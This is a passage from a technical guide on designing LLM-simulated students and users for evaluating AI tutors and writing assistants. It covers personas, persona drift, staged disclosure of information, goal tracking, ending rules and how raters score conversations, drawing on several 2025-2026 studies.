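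A few lines of code can reliably fix some of these faults without a better prompt, for example by removing typesetting marks or changing a message to lower case. Realistic grammar errors are harder to add with code, because random errors look artificial and a person's errors usually follow a pattern.

Adding more to a profile doesn't always help. When Dou and colleagues added knowledge and writing style to interaction style, the simulators followed the interaction attributes less well. They conclude that the models had trouble meeting so many requirements at once. The message lengths above are consistent with this. Both profiles describe how long the person's messages were, but tutoring messages averaged 23.5 words with interaction style alone and 34.7 with the full profile. However, people who give brief answers also tend to write in fragments, and the simulators matched conjunctions and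 sentence fragments better when the profile included interaction style.

A shorter profile may therefore be better even when more information is available. For tutoring, the interaction profile alone also gave the best rating agreement. Models released since 2024 may cope with longer lists, but the old faults remain. The instructions for judging simulators in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (October 2026) flag overly polished messages from terse users, formatting that the real user never used, several follow-up requests packed into one message, and simulators that slip back into the assistant's role by asking "How can I help?"

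### Personality traits

Many builders give their simulated students a personality instead of a list of observed habits. They usually base it on the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) also covers the Myers-Briggs types, which fewer builders use, and a version of the Big Five with items reworded for tutoring conversations.

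Trait profiles are quick to write and need no reference conversations, but they can be very coarse. In *The Imperfect Learner* (2025), a model reads a tutoring dialogue and labels each of the five traits "high" or "low", which allows only 32 personalities. These labels are also vague about behavior, since a student with "low conscientiousness" might skip a step, guess, change the subject or stop replying. A description such as "answers in a few words and often phrases an answer as a question" is much easier to follow and to check.

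The evidence for trait profiles is mixed. In *Personality-Driven Student Agent-Based Modeling in Mathematics Education*, Xiao and Shen (2026) gave simulated students Big Five personalities and had them take lessons, study alone and sit exams. They drew 14 criteria from 13 studies of how personality relates to learning, and found that 71.4% of the simulated students' behaviour agreed with those studies, a share equal to 10 of the 14 criteria. The studies describe tendencies across groups, so a simulator could meet most of the criteria without resembling any particular student.

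*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether models can rate feedback as a group of learners would. Adding Big Five traits generally brought the models' ratings closer to the learners', but it did not consistently improve their ranking of the feedback. The ranking matters more for deciding which of two tutors is better. The larger models reproduced the group's tendencies without personality information, while the smaller ones did poorly with or without it.

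Personality traits make more sense for testing whether a tutor adapts to personality, but observed habits are a better starting point for most other tests. *PATS* (2026) examined 281 chat logs from a real class and found that the AI tutor relied on the same question-and-answer approach with every student. The researchers then linked 17 teaching strategies to personality traits and gave simulated students different profiles based on those traits.

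### Whether a persona lasts

A simulated student may match its profile in the first message and drift away from it by the ninth. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues looked for this drift in five models in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026): Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They chose profiles of students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because a standard questionnaire can measure the symptoms. The profiles described strong, moderate or weak symptoms, with three wordings for each level. A fourth group of simulated students received only the instruction "You are a student".

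The researchers scored each persona from 0 to 36 in two ways. The simulated student filled in the questionnaire about itself, and three models that had not seen the profile rated its writing. On a sample of 20 texts, the models' ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

The first experiment tested whether separate runs gave the same persona. In 4,962 runs, about half set in a school and half in a workplace, the simulated person described a typical day and then answered the questionnaire. Students with strong symptoms rated themselves 30.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, while those with moderate symptoms averaged 18.0, with a standard deviation of 5.0. These figures combine all five models and all three wordings, so some of the spread comes from differences between models rather than from one model changing its behaviour. Even so, moderate profiles were harder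 to reproduce than strong ones. The researchers hypothesise that partial and borderline profiles may be the least reliable in general. If so, models could follow an instruction like "partial understanding" less consistently than "struggling".

The second experiment consisted of 3,952 conversations of nine turns each, a little longer than the average tutoring conversation in SimulatorArena. The researchers took both measurements after the third, sixth and ninth turns, and kept the questionnaire out of the conversation so that it could not remind the simulated student of the profile. In half the set-ups, the student talked freely with a model playing a friend. In the other half, it answered fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework.

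Over the free conversations about school, the questionnaire scores of students with strong symptoms changed by 0.1 points, but the raters' scores for their messages fell by 4.0. The raters' scores fell by 2.8 for students with moderate symptoms. With the fixed questions, both declines in the raters' scores were 0.1. The models could still describe the persona accurately when asked, but they showed less of it in conversation.

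This does not prove that the models had lost the persona, because a chat with a friend can move on to subjects where poor attention has no reason to appear, whereas a question about homework brings it up again. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues raise this explanation and add that repeated prompting can make a conversation less natural. A maths tutor that keeps asking for the next step may work more like the fixed questions, at least for traits such as giving short answers or being unsure. But the study did not include a tutor, and it measured whether the personas were stable, not whether they resembled real students with ADHD.

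Asking the simulator whether it is still in character is therefore a poor check. The students who received only "You are a student" had an average questionnaire score of 18.2, almost the same as for moderate symptoms, but the raters gave their writing 4.4. A better check is to compare the early and late messages of the same conversation with the profile. SimulatorArena's prompts repeat the profile for every new message, which may reduce drift, although the paper does not test this separately.

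## Revealing information in stages and ending the conversation

The prompt for a simulated writer contains everything the writer knows about the letter, and the model reads all of it before each message. Real users leave out things they know because typing takes effort, because the assistant hasn't asked, or because they haven't thought of them yet. None of these reasons applies to a model, so the builder has to decide what the simulated user may reveal and when. The builder also needs a rule for ending the conversation, because models trained as assistants tend to keep it going when they play the user.

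### A thank-you letter after a tornado

Dou and colleagues instruct the simulated writer to share its information and planning notes gradually, as people do in a natural conversation. In the prompt for the first message, they repeat that it should not share everything at once. In the version with a private thought, the model also considers which notes to share first.

In one of the paper's examples, a real worker used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a thank-you letter to a colleague, and two simulators then did the same task with the same assistant. The table lists what each revealed or asked for.

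| Turn | Real worker | Simulator without a profile | Simulator with a full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants a thank-you note | Colleague covered at work; tornado damaged the home; time off for repairs; colleague took on a weekend event after a full week | Colleague filled in at work; tornado damage; heartfelt but casual tone |
| 2 | Colleague filled in at work; casual tone; under 200 words | Help left the writer free to get the home repaired; wants more about the event | Weekend event after a long week; plans to offer dinner |
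| 3 | Storm damage to the house | Plans to offer dinner | Help left the writer free to deal with personal problems |
| 4 | Colleague took on a difficult shift | Nothing new; asks for a read-through | Nothing new; wants the help described as transformative |
| 5 | The treat is dinner, not coffee | Nothing new; asks for a grammar check | Nothing new; wants a smoother closing |
| 6 | Wants to sound humbled | (ended) | Under 300 words; asks for repetition to be cut |

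The simulator without a profile followed the instruction only in a narrow sense. Its first message had 85 words and left out little except the dinner, while the worker's had 12 words and gave no facts. The simulator with a profile did better, but it had still used up nearly all its facts by the third turn. Both simulators then spent the remaining turns asking for polish.

The worker also never revealed some details. The simulators had the worker's notes and presumably found the tornado and the weekend event there, but the worker mentioned only "storm damage" and a difficult shift. The worker brought up the dinner to correct the assistant's draft, which had offered the colleague coffee. A mistake in a draft can therefore lead a user to reveal a fact that the assistant never asked about.

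These differences affected the finished letters. The worker set a 200-word limit in the second turn and got a letter of about that length. The simulator without a profile never mentioned a limit and got one of about 460 words.

The worker's slow start was at least partly due to instructions in the interface. Workers were supposed to share their planning notes gradually instead of pasting them all into one message, and to have at least five meaningful exchanges. The instruction about pasting was marked as new and dated 3 January, which suggests that some workers had been pasting everything. The conversations therefore show how people reveal information when told to do so gradually, but not how many would otherwise put everything in the first message. A realistic set of simulated writers should probably include some who do.

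Telling the simulated user to share facts gradually does little to reward an assistant for asking good questions, because the user reveals the facts anyway. An assistant that writes a draft immediately and waits will hear about the dinner a turn or two later. The instruction does reward an assistant for adding each new fact without losing the earlier ones.

### Four other ways to hold information back

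**A hidden goal document.** In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to collaborate instead of simply answering. For the writing task, they used 100 articles from the website Medium as goal documents and summarised each one to guide the simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini. The assistant saw neither the article nor the summary. They prompted the simulated user to keep to the language style of the earlier user messages and to show typical user behaviours. After the conversation, a program compared the assistant's document with the original article using BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share.

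During training, the score for a whole conversation was, in plain notation:

R = S − min(λT, 1) + E

S is the match with the goal, T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and E is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. To judge a single reply, the researchers let the conversation continue with the simulated user for a few turns and scored the result. A question such as "What tone do you want?" adds nothing to the document at first, but it can earn a high score if the answer leads to a better draft.

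This rewards an assistant for finding out what the user has in mind without asking much of the user. Telling the untrained assistant to ask questions raised its BLEU score from 32.2 to 35.0, but it sometimes asked unnecessarily. The best trained version reached 38.5. The design's weakness is that few people who ask for help have a finished article in mind. An assistant could write something the user would like just as much and lose points because the wording differs.

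**Private notes released on request.** *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest rules. It trains an assistant to predict the user's next reply and revise its draft before showing it. The simulated writer has private notes and a target length. It may answer only the assistant's latest question, giving the minimum needed in at most two sentences and 400 characters. If the assistant shows a draft, the writer names the most important thing that is wrong or missing. If the assistant states an assumption and asks for confirmation, the writer replies "ok" or corrects it in one sentence.

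The rules for what a simulated user may reveal differ by task. In coding, the user knows exactly how the function should behave and answers every part of a question in full, but never pastes the specification. In maths, the user has the correct answer and may point out a wrong step, but must not reveal or hint at the answer. This user is an expert who wants a solution quickly, so it can test an assistant's problem solving but would be a poor student for testing a tutor.

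These rules did not reward an assistant for asking as many questions as possible. Zeng and colleagues let the assistant choose at each turn between asking a question, showing a draft and submitting its last draft. In a second set of training runs, they added a bonus for varying these choices, which made questions more common.

| Task | Questions as a share of all choices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.0% to 22.1% | 79.6 to 72.6 |
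| Coding | 2.9% to 20.6% | 51.1 to 48.9 |
| Writing | 32.7% to 46.1% | 19.1 to 18.8 |

The maths score is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant solved the problem, and the coding score is the percentage of tests that the program passed. The writing score measures overlap with a reference document, and its small drop is within the margin of error. The bonus rewarded variety instead of good questions, so some of the extra questions were probably poorly timed. The result still makes sense, because a maths problem is complete as stated and leaves nothing to ask about, while a request for a document leaves out most of what the assistant needs. The simulated user's comments on drafts also give the assistant a second way to get information. A builder who wants to measure questioning alone would have to remove those comments or make them vague.

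In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split a complete task into small pieces of information, which the simulated user releases over several turns whether or not the assistant asks for them. This tests whether the assistant can avoid committing too early and change course when a later piece contradicts its guess. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of the findings, models often made assumptions too soon and then relied on them instead of using what came later. The design also makes assistants easy to compare, because they all have access to the same facts, which the builder can also give in one message as a control. But it assumes that users eventually reveal everything, which the worker with the damaged house did not do.

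Naous and colleagues gave UserLM, the simulator they trained on WildChat, only a high-level summary of the user's intent. They had first tried giving it no intent, which left them unable to direct it towards a task, and then an intent containing everything in the user's messages, which it repeated while adding little. UserLM generates the details and wording itself from the summary, so an assistant has to handle vague or oddly phrased requests.

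One test of whether simulators reveal their intent gradually was to count the words their messages shared with a summary of that intent, ignoring common words such as "the". Lower overlap counted as better because real users' messages also shared very few words with the summaries. UserLM did better than existing simulators on this measure. However, the measure detects copying more than timing. A simulator would also have low overlap if it revealed everything in its first message but in its own words, or if it changed the subject.

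For the tornado letter, the five rules might work out as follows.

| Rule | How the dinner comes up | What helps the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share gradually | When the simulator decides to mention it | Adding new facts without losing old ones |
| Hidden goal document | When a question or a draft brings it out | Finding out what the user has in mind, briefly |
| Notes on request | When the assistant asks how to end the letter, or leaves the dinner out of a draft | Specific questions and early drafts |
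| Pieces | In one of the turns, even if the assistant asks nothing | Not guessing too early, and revising properly |
| High-level intent | Perhaps never, or as a different treat that the simulator makes up | Coping with vague or unusual requests |

The best way to compare writing assistants is probably to give the simulated writer a set of notes that it reveals only when asked. Every assistant can then draw on the same facts, and an assistant can still learn more by asking better questions. Builders could add a small chance that the simulated writer volunteers a fact, as real writers do.

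None of these rules fits a student very well, because a student who divides before subtracting doesn't know that the order is the problem, whereas a writer knows that the dinner is in the notes. If a tutor asks where the student is stuck, a simulator that releases its notes on request would reply that it doesn't know which operation to undo first, which gives the tutor the diagnosis. A better rule is for the simulated student to reveal a misunderstanding only by acting on it. If the tutor asks where it is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, it might write "idk, 20 divided by 3 isnt a whole number", and the tutor would have to work out why it was dividing.

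### How disclosure goes wrong

Telling a model not to reveal everything often isn't enough, as the 85-word first message shows. Limiting the length of messages helps, and so does a rule that ties each answer to a question. Keeping the facts out of the prompt until they are needed is more reliable. A separate program could hold the notes and pass the simulator one fact when the assistant asks for it, though this adds another possible source of errors.

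Invented facts are harder to notice. Dou and colleagues do not forbid them in their role prompt, while Zeng and colleagues tell the simulated writer to use only its own material and, if the answer isn't there, to say that it doesn't mind or will leave the matter to the assistant. That reply works for a question about paragraph breaks but sounds strange if the assistant has asked for the colleague's name, which any real writer would know. Builders can avoid most of these cases by reading a few trial conversations and adding the missing facts to the notes.

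The assistant may also invent details. In its second message, the tornado simulator without a profile asked for a sentence or two on how significant the weekend event was, without saying what kind of event. The finished letter describes an annual client appreciation event that takes weeks to prepare. None of the simulated writer's messages mentions clients, so the assistant almost certainly made this up. In its next message, the simulated writer thanked the assistant for the additional details. A real person would know that the colleague had organised no such event, and would probably not send the letter. Simulated writers should therefore check each draft against their notes and object to anything false.

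Language models are also good at the task the user wants done, so a simulated writer can easily start writing the letter itself. If it dictates three polished sentences and the assistant pastes them in, the score reflects the simulator's writing. Zeng and colleagues forbid the simulated writer from dictating whole sentences or paragraphs, and the simulated coding user from writing code or step-by-step algorithms. The rule may be a little too strict for letters, since the real worker asked for an exact change of wording, from "coffee" to "dinner".

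The simulated user may also lose track of the goal it was given. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read roughly 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, played customers with goals such as returning one item and exchanging another. They sorted the failures into five kinds.

| Failure | Share of failures |
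|---|---|
| Forgetting or mixing up parts of the goal | 33% |
| Contradicting the instructions or the facts given | 23% |
| Ending too early, or never ending | 21% |
| Running out of turns before finishing | 12% |
| Getting stuck on one part, or stopping after one part | 11% |

In one case of contradiction, the instructions gave the customer no credit card details, and the simulator made some up when the booking required them. The last three kinds of failure concern the timing or length of the conversation and together account for 44% of the total.

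### Keeping track of the goal

Mehri and colleagues propose tracking the user's goal explicitly. A language model first splits the goal into parts of five types: objectives (tasks to complete), requirements (conditions on those tasks), preferences (such as an aisle seat), profile (facts about the user) and policies (how the user behaves, such as revealing little about themselves). After each turn, another model updates the status of every part.

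The updates follow fixed rules. Objectives and requirements start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. "Attempted" means the simulated user made a proper effort but the assistant or system could not do what was asked. This avoids blaming the user for the assistant's failures. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user expresses them. Profile facts and policies start as aligned, and a single breach makes them misaligned for the rest of the conversation.

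The real worker's letter might look like this after the second turn:

| Part of the goal | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Get a finished thank-you letter | Objective | Incomplete |
| Mention the storm damage | Requirement | Incomplete |
| Offer the colleague dinner | Requirement | Incomplete |
| Casual tone | Preference | Aligned |
| Under 200 words | Preference | Aligned |
| Share notes gradually | Policy | Aligned |

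The researchers used this list in three stages. First, they added the current list to the simulator's instructions before each message. Second, they had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, hold conversations using the list and write out its reasoning. They fine-tuned the two small models on the results so that these models could keep track without the list. Third, they used reinforcement learning to reward messages that matched the goal. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across the five types of parts at each stage. The airline and retail tasks come from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and the third column uses 150 harder goals that the researchers built in the style of an older set of booking dialogues.

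| Simulator | Airline | Retail | Harder goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt only | 82.7 | 82.0 | 61.3 |
| with the list | 84.1 | 81.4 | 63.7 |
| after fine-tuning | 89.7 | 79.7 | 72.3 |
| after reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 81.8 | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| with the list | 87.2 | 85.8 | 71.6 |
| after fine-tuning | 87.4 | 83.9 | 73.7 |
| after reinforcement learning | 91.2 | 85.7 | 80.0 |

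The full training helped both models on all three sets, by up to 14.1 percentage points. A team without training resources could copy only the list. Used alone, the list helped Llama 3.1 8B on the airline and retail tasks but lowered the score of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, from 83.0 to 73.9 on the harder goals. Repeating the original goal before each message, without a record of progress, also helped, though generally less than the full list.

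An instruction to share notes gradually is a policy, so the results for policies matter most for staged disclosure. The models followed policies far less often than any other type of instruction. On the retail tasks, the five models tested followed between 37% and 46% of policies with a prompt alone, and between 47% and 59% with the list. These figures are less certain than the rest, because human annotators agreed with the tracking model on 73% of the policy statuses, compared with 86% overall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably follow policies better, but a builder should still check this type of instruction first.

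The method would also need a change for writing tasks. It counts a preference as misaligned until the user expresses it, which encourages the simulator to mention everything on the list. A simulated writer that correctly shares notes only when asked would therefore score badly. Adding a "not asked yet" status would solve this. For simulated students, builders should probably leave the objective "solve the problem" off the list, because it has the same fault as the role prompt's instruction to show progress.

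### Rules for ending the conversation

In SimulatorArena, the simulated user decides when to stop, and sends a fixed phrase in place of a message. The prompt by Dou and colleagues gives the student three reasons to do so:

- it believes it has solved the problem or understands enough to solve it;
- the tutor has explained everything and the student has nothing more to say;
- the conversation is no longer productive, for example because it is going in circles or the tutor is unhelpful.

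The writer has two reasons, which are satisfaction with the document and an unproductive conversation.

The student's first reason for ending the conversation depends on a belief that can be wrong. In the harmonic mean conversation described earlier, the student without a profile left after five turns, satisfied with three incorrect pairs. With the same question and tutor, a simulated student with an interaction profile kept going after the solution was complete. The tutor listed the five basic pairs in its fourth reply and completed the solution by adding the reversed ones in its fifth. The student then spent three turns asking about symmetry and about ordered pairs in other kinds of problems. In its ninth message, it asked whether the pairs were complete, as it had in its fifth. This looks very much like going in circles, but the rule had not ended the conversation.

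The fixed phrase also doesn't include a reason for stopping, so the transcript ends the same way whether the student is satisfied or frustrated. The real workers had to say why they ended the session, with options such as feeling confident enough to solve the problem or finding the tutor unhelpful. Asking the simulator for a reason, in a field that the assistant never sees, would take almost no extra work and would let builders compare its reasons with the workers' reasons.

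For the writing task, Dou and colleagues also have a prompt that instructs a separate model to find the turn at which a conversation should end. The model receives the document's type, its purpose and all of the user's messages. It comments briefly on each turn, then gives the number of the last turn that helped to produce a satisfactory document and one of the writer's two reasons for stopping. For the tornado simulator without a profile, the model could reasonably choose the third turn, because the simulator only asks for checks in the fourth and fifth.

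A second model is useful for deciding when to end the conversation because it can review the whole exchange and doesn't have to play the user. But it doesn't receive the assistant's messages, even though one reason to end the conversation is that they are unhelpful. It has to infer this from the user's complaints, and simulated users rarely complain. Builders could include the assistant's messages, but this would cost more.

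Zeng and colleagues do not let the simulated user decide when to end the conversation. In writing and coding, the assistant ends the task by submitting its work, which tests whether it can tell when it has enough information. Their untrained assistant failed this test. Although its prompt told it to ask questions before writing, it submitted its first draft in every writing conversation and so never received feedback. In maths, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant gives the correct answer. This makes scoring simple, but the assistant can infer from any further user message that its last answer was wrong.

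### Turn limits

Nearly every set-up also has a maximum number of turns, if only to control costs. Mehri and colleagues allowed 10 turns, and Zeng and colleagues allowed four in maths and six in coding and writing. A limit based on WildChat would be far too low for tutoring. About 91% of its conversations have five turns or fewer, but most of those are single requests. In SimulatorArena, workers' conversations averaged more than five turns with every tutor except Phi-3 medium.

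If many conversations reach the turn limit, the limit is setting their length. This happened when Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant without a penalty for taking up the user's time. All its writing conversations lasted the full six turns, while those of the version trained with the penalty averaged 4.9. The two versions scored almost the same (19.2 and 19.1). A sensible limit is one that few of the reference conversations would reach, and builders should report how many simulated conversations hit it.

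### What a badly timed ending does to the score

In SimulatorArena's writing task, people averaged 6.9 turns, the simulator with a private thought averaged 8.8, and the one that also had a length range averaged 11.9. Short messages explain much of the increase from 8.8 to 11.9. The simulator without the private thought averaged 6.0 turns, so the thought may prolong the conversation. It includes what to improve next, and a model will usually find something to improve if it looks.

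The human average for writing is also an imperfect target, because the interface instructions called for at least five exchanges. This may be why the average varied little between writing assistants, from 6.3 to 7.6 turns. In tutoring, it depended heavily on the tutor, ranging from 4.1 to 10.1 turns. A simulator could match the overall tutoring average and still be wrong about every tutor, so builders should compare the averages for each tutor separately.

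Ending the conversation too early favours tutors that explain the solution over tutors that ask questions. Suppose one tutor explains the whole solution in its second reply, and another asks a question at each step and needs eight turns. If the simulated student leaves after five turns, only the first conversation contains the correct answer. SimulatorArena's method of finding the student's final answer makes this bias worse. If the student states no answer, the model that extracts it looks for one that the tutor has confirmed or repeated. The first tutor could therefore get credit for an answer that the student never worked out, while the second tutor's student is marked wrong. In writing tasks, an early ending leaves out whatever the user had not yet mentioned, which hurts an assistant that begins with questions more than one that begins with a draft.

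A simulated user that stops too late gives a weak assistant more chances. A tutor whose first three explanations fail may succeed with the fourth, although a real pupil would have left after the second. Extra turns can also harm a good assistant's work. If the simulated writer keeps asking for improvements after a letter is finished, the assistant may make unnecessary changes, and the writer will thank it for them. A rater that reads the whole conversation may take these thanks as a sign of quality.

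A builder can measure how much the termination rule matters by scoring the same conversations at several points, such as after the third, fifth and eighth turns and where the simulated user stopped. If the ranking of the assistants stays the same, the rule matters little. If it changes, the builder has to find out when real users would have left.

### Learning when people leave

Real users usually stop replying without announcing that they are finished, and an ordinary prompt cannot imitate this well. Naous and colleagues added an end-of-conversation marker to UserLM's vocabulary. In training, this marker followed the assistant's last reply in each real conversation, where the user's next message would have been. UserLM therefore learned to end conversations from examples of people leaving, rather than from a list of reasons to leave.

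They tested this on PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations. The test is whether a simulator produces the marker at the point where the real user stopped, and not before. The researchers scored the result with F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the simulator's endings that match real endings, and R is the share of real endings that the simulator found. Suppose there are 100 conversations of five turns each, so that users could leave at 500 points and did so at 100 of them. A simulator that never leaves is right at 400 of the 500 points, or 80%, but its F1 is 0 because it finds no endings. One that leaves 100 times and is right 60 times has a P, R and F1 of 0.6. F1 therefore penalises both endless conversations and early exits.

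UserLM was better at ending conversations than existing simulators, including assistant models prompted to send the end-of-conversation marker once they believed the user's intent was fulfilled. That instruction may explain part of the advantage, since people also leave because they are bored, annoyed or out of time. The test uses the endings of existing conversations, and a simulator that does well on them may still end its own conversations badly if its earlier messages are unrealistic.

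A simulator that learns when to end a conversation also picks up the habits of the people in its training data. Most WildChat conversations end after one exchange, so a simulated student trained only on them might leave before the tutor had taught anything. A team testing a tutor would need examples of students leaving tutoring sessions, including students who gave up.

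## Scoring the tutor or writing assistant

When the conversation ends, the rater can score it in two ways. An interaction rating is a mark from 1 to 10 for how well the assistant conducted the conversation. An outcome measure is a score for what the conversation produced, usually the student's answer or the finished document. The two scores can differ. For example, a tutor that dictates the solution may get a low interaction rating even though the student ends up with the right answer.

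### The interaction rating

To rate a tutor, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the maths problem, the transcript and a description of five levels of tutoring, but not the correct answer. A score of 1 or 2 means the explanations are unclear, disorganised or incorrect. A 5 or 6 means they help somewhat but may lack depth or contain small inaccuracies. A 9 or 10 means they are exceptionally clear and the student can confidently apply the concepts. GPT-4o writes an analysis and lists strengths and weaknesses before giving a score.

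For writing assistants, the rater receives only the conversation, and its scale differs from the one the human workers used. The workers' scale gave a 5 or 6 to an assistant with partially relevant responses that contained errors, while the rater's instructions give a 3 or 4 for much the same description. This does not affect which assistant comes first, but the rater's average for an assistant is not directly comparable with the workers' average.

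### Marking answers and documents

Checking whether a simulated student solved the problem takes two steps, each with its own prompt. First, the model copies out the last answer the student gave or confirmed, or reports that there was no clear answer. Then it compares that answer with the key and judges whether they are equivalent, so that 0.5 counts as correct when the key has 1/2. Both prompts include an instruction not to solve the problem, because the model might otherwise work out the right answer and read it into a vague message.

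The human workers submitted a solution after the chat, so their answers needed no such search. A simulated student may understand the method but end the chat without stating a total. Builders could avoid this by asking it for a final answer in a separate message that the tutor never sees.

For a document, a model reads the whole conversation, applies every change in order and outputs only the final text. The rater then receives this text with the document's type and purpose, the limits of 100 and 500 words, and the user's preferences for style and structure. The rater gives a mark from 1 to 10 for clarity, completeness, correctness and relevance.

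The rater does not receive the user's notes, so it has little chance of noticing false details. The thank-you letter in which the assistant invented a client appreciation event could score well for being specific. Adding the notes to the prompt would let the rater check the facts.

### Choosing a rater

Dou and colleagues tested five language models as raters on the conversations with real users, which the users had already rated themselves. Some people rate more generously than others, so the researchers first standardized each user's ratings by subtracting that user's average and dividing by the standard deviation. They pooled the ratings of users who had rated only one or two conversations.

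They then averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulty levels or document types. They compared each model's ranking of the groups with the users' ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4o reached 0.83 for tutoring, 0.89 for interaction in the writing task and 0.83 for the finished documents. It had the highest correlation for interaction in both tasks, and the researchers used it as the rater from then on.

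A model may also score its own work too highly. GPT-4o gave its highest average tutoring score to itself, but three of the other four raters and the human workers also rated it highest. Dou and colleagues concluded that it was the best tutor of the nine. Comparing rankings would miss a smaller bias, such as an extra half point for an assistant that would have ranked first anyway. To detect that, researchers would have to check whether a model's scores exceed the human ratings by more for itself than for other models.

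### A wrong answer and a satisfied student

The harmonic mean conversation from the earlier sections shows what a rater can miss. The problem asks for the number of ordered pairs of positive integers with 2xy/(x + y) = 20. Multiplying out gives

xy − 10x − 10y = 0

and adding 100 to both sides gives

(x − 10)(y − 10) = 100.

The factors can't both be negative, because x and y are positive, so each factor would lie between −10 and 0 and their product would be less than 100. So x − 10 must be one of the nine positive divisors of 100, which are 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 100. The nine pairs are (11, 110), (12, 60), (14, 35), (15, 30), (20, 20) and the first four reversed.

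The tutor used a rule from completing the square. It halved the 10, squared the result to get 25, and added that, which led to (x − 5)(y − 5) = 25. The simulated student added 5 to the factors of 25 and got the three wrong pairs. It then thanked the tutor and said it felt more confident. Substituting one of the pairs, (6, 30), into the original formula would have exposed the mistake, since 2 × 6 × 30 / 36 is 10.

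The outcome measure handles this case well, because three wrong pairs do not match a key of nine. The interaction rating is less reliable. Dou and colleagues tell the rater to use the student's feedback and questions "as a gauge" of how helpful, clear and responsive the tutor was. In this conversation, the student expresses gratitude and confidence, which is close to their description of a 9 or 10. The rubric penalises incorrect explanations, but without a key the rater has to redo the algebra to find the mistake. Current models would probably find this one, though they could miss a subtler fault, such as a correct explanation that does not address the student's misunderstanding.

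Feedback from real students is a better gauge. The worker who tried the same problem guessed "5 and 15?" and later wrote that they didn't understand how two separate variables could be the same number. A rater can tell from messages like these which explanations failed. Such messages may also have helped GPT-4o reach its correlation of 0.83, which was calculated entirely from conversations with real users. A rater that does well on those conversations may do worse when the student is pleased with everything.

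One remedy is to give the rater the solution and have it score correctness separately. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a tutor. The rater sees the reference solution and the simulated student's state of knowledge, and scores eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance, emotional support and whether the tutor withheld the answer. In the evaluation of finished tutors, GPT-5.1 scored 94.1 out of 100 for accuracy but 51.6 for withholding the answer, a weakness that a single rating could easily hide. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, but the rater was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a second rater from another company would have been useful.

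Builders can also test how much a rater relies on feedback. They could delete the student's thanks from a set of transcripts and have the rater score them again, or change one number in a tutor's correct explanation and see whether the rating falls.

### Solving the problem and learning from it

A simulated student may answer correctly at the end of a conversation only because the tutor gave it the answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, compared how often a simulated student solved a problem alone before and after the conversation. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers chose problems that it solved in 1% to 60% of attempts. They sampled several answers after each conversation and measured the share that were correct. A separate model, Gemma 3 27B, judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

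They also used the student's solve rate to train tutors based on Qwen 2.5 7B. The reward for a conversation was the solve rate afterwards, minus a penalty λ if any judge found that the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. With λ = 0.75, a conversation that brought the student to a 75% solve rate earned 0.75 if no judge objected and 0 if any did. The table shows the results on 500 problems kept out of training.

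| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

A tutor that gave away nine solutions in ten would beat GPT-4o if judged only by the rise, because the student answers the same problem with the conversation still in view and can copy the solution. The rise therefore can't be interpreted without the leak rate. Even together, the two do not measure learning, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues write would take a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

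Such a test is hard to give a prompted model. The lesson doesn't change the model itself, so if researchers remove the conversation from the prompt, the simulated student is back where it started. A practical compromise is to keep the conversation in the prompt and set a new problem. After a lesson on 3x + 5 = 20, the student might have to solve 4x + 7 = 31, where copying x = 5 would give the wrong answer. SimulatorArena's interface did something similar for human workers, who moved on to a second problem with similar concepts once they felt they had solved the first. A correct answer to the new problem would not show whether the simulated student's progress resembles a real pupil's.

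*EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) also tested a simulated student before and after teaching, but with 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, some at doctoral level. The student, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 47.73% correctly at first. For each question, a teacher model received the student's reasoning and whether the answer was right, then had five exchanges with the student. The teacher did not receive the answer options, so it could not name the correct letter. The student then answered the same question again with the conversation included in its prompt.

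The 14 teachers raised the student's score by 1.20 to 11.01 percentage points. Larger models were not always better teachers. Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest gain, compared with 6.14 points for the 405B version and 3.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

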